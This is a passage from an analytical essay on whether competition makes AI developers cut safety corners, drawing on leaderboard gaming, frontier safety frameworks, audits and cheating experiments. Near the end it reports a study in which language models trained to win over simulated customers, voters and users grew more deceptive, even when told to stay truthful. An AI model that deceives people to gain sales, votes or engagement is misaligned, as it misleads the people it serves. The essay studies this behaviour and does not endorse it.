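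LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as LMArena's system could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrank to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so a gain there does not show that a model would rise in the Arena.

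LMArena argues that choosing the best version gives the public a better model, which is true if the versions really differ in quality. New votes also reduce the error due to luck. If the first 2,000 votes put a score 20 points too high, another 2,000 would roughly halve the error. However, a company gets most of its publicity in the first days after a release, when the error is largest.

Singh and colleagues propose a stricter remedy than LMArena does. They want every score published and suggest limiting companies to, for example, three private versions at a time. In the example above, the best of three equal versions would score about 8 points too high. LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The best of exactly ten versions would score about 15 points too high, and this rule would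 not cover it.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the ranking and believed that the Arena had shown its model to too few users. Both they and LMArena have a stake in the result. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere submitted private versions so the study could measure their effect, and had not done so before.

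Whether this counts as cheating depends on the rules. In the Zurich die experiment, students who rolled several times and reported their best number were lying, because the instructions asked for the first roll. The Arena's operator allowed companies to test many versions of a model and publish the best score. The companies exploited the ranking, which can mislead the public even if no one makes a false statement. The episode does not show that competition caused this behaviour, because there is no comparison with companies that weren't competing for a ranking.

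### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs before they develop it further or release it. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all account for the possibility that a rival will be less careful.

OpenAI writes that if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

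Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause's conditions prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a careless rival's, but the rival's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may weaken its own. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could cut its own to 4 and still meet the requirement to stay ahead. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

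Google DeepMind's clause concerns the release of models that could help people do serious harm. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google argues that if similar models are already available with few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It adds that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The clause does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

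The argument from marginal risk can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose five companies each offer an unprotected model that would help an attacker equally well. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker could still use the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger, even though the five models together create all of it.

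Anthropic cited this kind of collective problem as its reason for changing its policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

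It makes some promises that depend on its competitors. The first two below apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All those with such a model have strong protections | To match or exceed those protections, and to delay until it does |
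| One has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. If an argument about marginal risk is a major part of a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

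### A disclosed exception and a broken promise

Most of the experiments measure lying, which a company does if it skips a safeguard while claiming to apply it. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses are exceptions published in advance, so using them deceives nobody as long as the companies announce when they do.

Anthropic's policy change is harder to classify. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment.

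Anthropic replaced its promise openly and writes that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. By its account, it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors. This is different from secretly breaking the promise, but people who joined or trusted the company because of it still lost an assurance they had relied on. The change is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself gives its rivals as the reason. But rivals can be a convenient excuse, and outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the decision.

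### Restraint under competition

Some developers have limited their models or their work despite the race. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far better than the previous model's 33%. Moonshot gave up performance only on the ability it wanted to limit, a smaller sacrifice than a loss of general performance would have been.

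In another example, OpenAI made a larger sacrifice. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI also paused some training. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.

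A simple theory of racing would not predict this, since OpenAI volunteered information that made its product look dangerous. But OpenAI had a strong reason to act, because a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had recently drawn attention to its security. The pause was also partial. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the most dangerous level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Whether it had followed the rule in August therefore depends on whether the new security measures were already adequate.

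Two rivals can also restrain themselves together. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in encryption methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research. Because they acted jointly, each could hold back without losing ground to the other, which removes much of the reason to cheat. Companies that have not signed can still pursue the same findings.

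These cases rule out the claim that competition always makes developers less careful. They do not show how often developers stay careful under competition, because companies have more reason to publicise their caution than their shortcuts.

### Who stays and who leaves

If scrupulous people avoid competitive workplaces, frontier developers may employ people who are more willing to cut corners. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Departures could slow a company that needs scarce expertise, and those who leave are free to criticise it in public.

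The tournament experiments give employees a further reason to leave a competing AI developer. Their evidence that competing changes people is stronger than their evidence that it attracts dishonest people, so a careful employee who stays may become less careful.

The case for staying depends on what insiders can see and stop. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and protect them from retaliation. Suppose each of 200 readers has a 2% chance of reporting a dangerous omission. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If the most conscientious readers leave and the average chance per reader falls to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report drops to 33%.

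In this example, a company can lose some of its careful staff with little effect, but losing nearly all of them has a large effect. Real colleagues also influence one another, so a culture of silence could keep everyone from speaking up. Both arguments are plausible and the evidence for the selection effect is weak, so it is unclear whether this feature leads to more cheating or less.

### Auditors and penalties

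Outsiders know little about whether developers follow their own rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the public cannot tell whether such a team exists, a developer could easily hide a skipped test, which points to more cheating.

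Detection of cheating may soon improve. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set.

Some companies have voluntarily gone further. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from four outside organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest and publication.

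About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only in limited cases, such as when a model can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or get all their income from companies like it, a rule that addresses the conflict of interest New York's testing stations had.

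In Evans and colleagues' experiment, students cheated less when audits became more likely, while an extra penalty had no clear effect. This is a reason to prioritize access for auditors, but penalties could matter more to a company that calculates its costs. Suppose skipping a safety test avoids a delay worth $100 million and auditors would catch the omission one time in four. A company that cares only about money would be deterred only if being caught cost it more than $400 million. A company that breaks a voluntary rule may lose customers or staff but may not be fined.

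### Deception without a dishonest developer

Competition can also produce deception that no employee chose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Increase in success | Increase in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
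| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more deceptive even when El and Zou told them to remain truthful, so a developer could train a model in good faith and still get one that misleads people. Reluctance to lie restrains many participants in the tournament experiments, but it would not prevent this kind of deception, because nobody at the company would have decided to lie.

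The percentages are relative changes, so a rise of 188.6% could mean that disinformation went from 1% of posts to about 3%. The audiences were simulated. A model trained to please an audience might also have changed in the same way without a competitor.

### Where the comparison fails

The size of the effect in the laboratory cannot predict how often companies cheat. Huber and colleagues' estimate for cheating is an average over thousands of individuals. There are only a few frontier developers, and a serious violation by one of them could matter more than the average conduct of the others.

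We can't conclude from Abeler and colleagues' work that huge stakes would leave honesty unchanged, because their participants had no competitors and could not go out of business. A developer that falls behind may lose the funding it needs to survive, and Shleifer's argument is about that situation.

An individual's conscience is also a poor guide to an organisation's behaviour. In most experiments, one person decides to lie, tells the lie and keeps the money. In a company, three different people may do these things, and each may feel only partly responsible. Wu and Bayer's teams showed that dividing the fine changes who wants to cheat. On the other hand, a company may need many people to stay silent to hide a violation, while a student can misreport a die roll without anyone else knowing.

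Laboratory contestants who are anonymous and meet only once cannot punish each other later or build a reputation. AI developers compete again with every new model, so they have more reason than those contestants to keep agreements. But repeated contact can also help rivals cheat together, as it did in sumo, so companies are not necessarily more honest than the contestants in Lyon.

Finally, a lie in the laboratory costs another participant or the researchers a small sum, while OpenAI's framework concerns harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Dato and colleagues observed how people behaved when a bystander stood to lose £1, and we can infer almost nothing from that about how an executive would weigh a faster release against thousands of lives.
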